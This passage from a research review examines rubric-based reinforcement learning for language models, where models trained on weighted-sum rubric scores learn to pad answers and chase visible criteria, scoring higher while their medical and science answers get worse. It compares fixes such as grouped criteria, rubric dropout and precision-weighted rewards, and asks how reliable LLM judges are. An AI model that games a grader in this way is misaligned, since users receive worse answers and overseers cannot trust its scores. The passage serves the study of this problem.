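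| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, important criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score after reading the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training, and coverage rose further. Shortening the answers by about 42% recovered almost none of the lost points, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

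But the derivation can't fully explain ProRubric's advantage. A version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, almost the same as the all-or-nothing version. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score worked equally well. In all of these methods, the judge considers several criteria together before giving credit, which suggests that judging each criterion in isolation hurts training.

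Outside medicine, the effect was smaller or absent. For this comparison, the researchers used four general questions about appropriateness, such as whether an answer avoids repetition and puts the main point first.

| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
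| Dialogue | +2.4 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing responses improved under either reward, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why. The science results also fit the theory poorly, because appropriateness fell even though responses earned nothing for naming an item. The researchers attribute that fall to rewarding unrequested but relevant material. But the writing rubrics rewarded such material even more, and writing responses improved. Extra detail may be more welcome in a story than in an answer to a specific question.

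### Missing criteria or the wrong arithmetic

Mahmoud and colleagues think the main problem is what rubrics leave out, especially penalties for misleading or bloated answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Rubric Armor*. In one of their examples, an answer that says Paris is the capital of France and is in Asia gets full marks because the rubric only checks the capital. Before training begins, their system has one model write bad answers that pass a rubric and another revise the rubric to catch them.

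*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that aggregation matters even when the criteria stay the same, and its results for grouping without rewriting support this. But an experiment in its appendix also supports the other side. The researchers added a single criterion to every medical rubric, which asked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the user. Appropriateness after training was:

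| | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 43.1 |

The new criterion helped about as much as the grouping, and the two together recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 points lost, so both explanations seem partly right. The added criterion had an advantage, though, because it rewarded almost the same thing the test measured. Even with both changes, the trained model scored 11 points below the untrained one. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, likewise blame both the qualities that rubrics miss and an imbalance among those they cover.

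Aggregation may matter less when no model is being trained on the score. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how they were weighted and combined, and found no consistent improvement in rubric evaluation. This is compatible with the training results because few ordinary answers exploit the weighted sum, but training on it makes such answers more common.

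A weighted sum can also favour visible qualities when the weights are equal and the judge correctly identifies the better response on each criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that judges who give graded scores may separate good from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 for useful headings and 0.1 for poor ones, but only 0.6 for correct facts and 0.4 for wrong ones, because it is less sure about facts. Improving the headings then raises the total four times as much as correcting the facts. Turning every score into a yes or no would equalise these gains, but it also produces many ties.

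A stricter option is to treat some criteria as essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the usual weighted sum but sets it to zero if an answer clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If giving the correct dose were essential, the formatted back-pain answer would score zero despite its other merits. However, all the answers to a hard prompt may score zero, which leaves GRPO with no better answer to reinforce. When the ProRubric researchers put all the criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards, and coverage was lower.

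*Eat Your Precision* puts the cost of unnecessary content into the reward. It calls the usual rubric score recall, and defines precision as the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines them:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, an answer with recall of 0.9 and precision of 0.2 scores 0.33, while one with recall of 0.7 and precision of 0.6 scores 0.65. A long answer therefore can't make up for its padding by covering a few more criteria. A model trained on this reward covered a similar share of the rubric to one trained on the usual score, in answers 2.6 times shorter. On one medical test, LLM judges preferred it to the untrained model 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the model trained on the usual score.

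### Training on part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps a rubric's criteria and weighted sum but ignores a new random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. An answer template that satisfies one criterion, such as "well organised", therefore earns credit for it only part of the time.

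GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them on separate questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, Claude's score on hard HealthBench questions peaked at about step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Claude's scores were:

| Test and method | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
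|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about 50% dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the score fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 with it. The improvement was at most 3 points in medicine and 7 in science across all model sizes, and each result comes from a single run. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

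Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward headings and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved Claude's scores further.

Dropout makes it harder for a model to rely on any one criterion, but it can't correct a rubric that favours visible qualities. Each criterion keeps the same relative influence on the reward when averaged over many random selections. If 90% of the weight is on including things, the model still gets most of its reward for including things.

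Stopping at the peak would have given roughly the same medical score as dropout, but finding the peak normally requires a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no judge. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without seeing it. That difference shrinks while the model is learning the rubric's requirements. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. GPT-4o-mini's score didn't show when to stop, because it was highest at or near the end of training.

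### Checking rubrics with holistic judges

The claim that these models got worse rests partly on overall verdicts from LLM judges that had no rubric. Rubrics are meant to improve on such verdicts, so if the verdicts are unreliable, they are weak evidence that a rubric has failed.

LLM judges often favour longer answers and formatting, but here they preferred the untrained model's shorter answers, so their usual biases do not easily explain this result. However, Mahmoud and colleagues had told the judges to mark down padding and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Those instructions may have led the judges to penalise length more than they otherwise would have, or more than a user would.

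Two holistic judges with the same instructions can also disagree almost completely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna compare answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing the rubric. The table leaves out ties and pairs where the verdict depended on the order of the answers:

| Domain | DeepSeek preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model |
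|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek apparently favored the extra content despite the length, and GPT-5.6 Luna did not. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would reach the opposite conclusion from one who used only GPT-5.6 Luna.

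The same difficulty affects tests of the remedies. *Eat Your Precision* used the judging instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which penalise the same padding and errors as the reward used to train its model. A high win rate is therefore partly a result of training on similar criteria, although the model also did well with other instructions. *Rubric Armor* checks its rubrics by measuring how often they favour the answer labelled as better in existing preference data. That rate rose from 70.1% to 77.1%. If those labels favour headings, a rubric that rewards headings will look accurate. This matters less for the maths and coding questions in its tests, where one can check which solution is right.

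Physician-written criteria provide a partly independent standard. The appropriateness criteria did not come from preference votes or from the training rubrics, and they concern specific decisions, such as whether an answer tells the user clearly to seek emergency care. Three LLM judges who applied them all found a decline after training with the weighted sum:

| Judge | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
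| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size. Doubao-lite, which measured the smallest decline, is from the same model family as the judge used in training and may miss some of the same flaws.

Having physicians write the criteria is not enough by itself. Physicians also wrote HealthBench's detailed criteria, and scores on those rose. The two sets gave opposite results because the detailed criteria mostly measure how much of the relevant content an answer covers, while the other set mostly measures whether the answer handles the main decision well.

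An LLM still has to apply the physicians' criteria. DeepSeek's agreement with individual physicians, measured by balanced F1, was 0.62, close to the 0.65 for an average physician. On criteria about complex responses, DeepSeek scored 0.45 and an average physician scored 0.57. Neither study had physicians compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.
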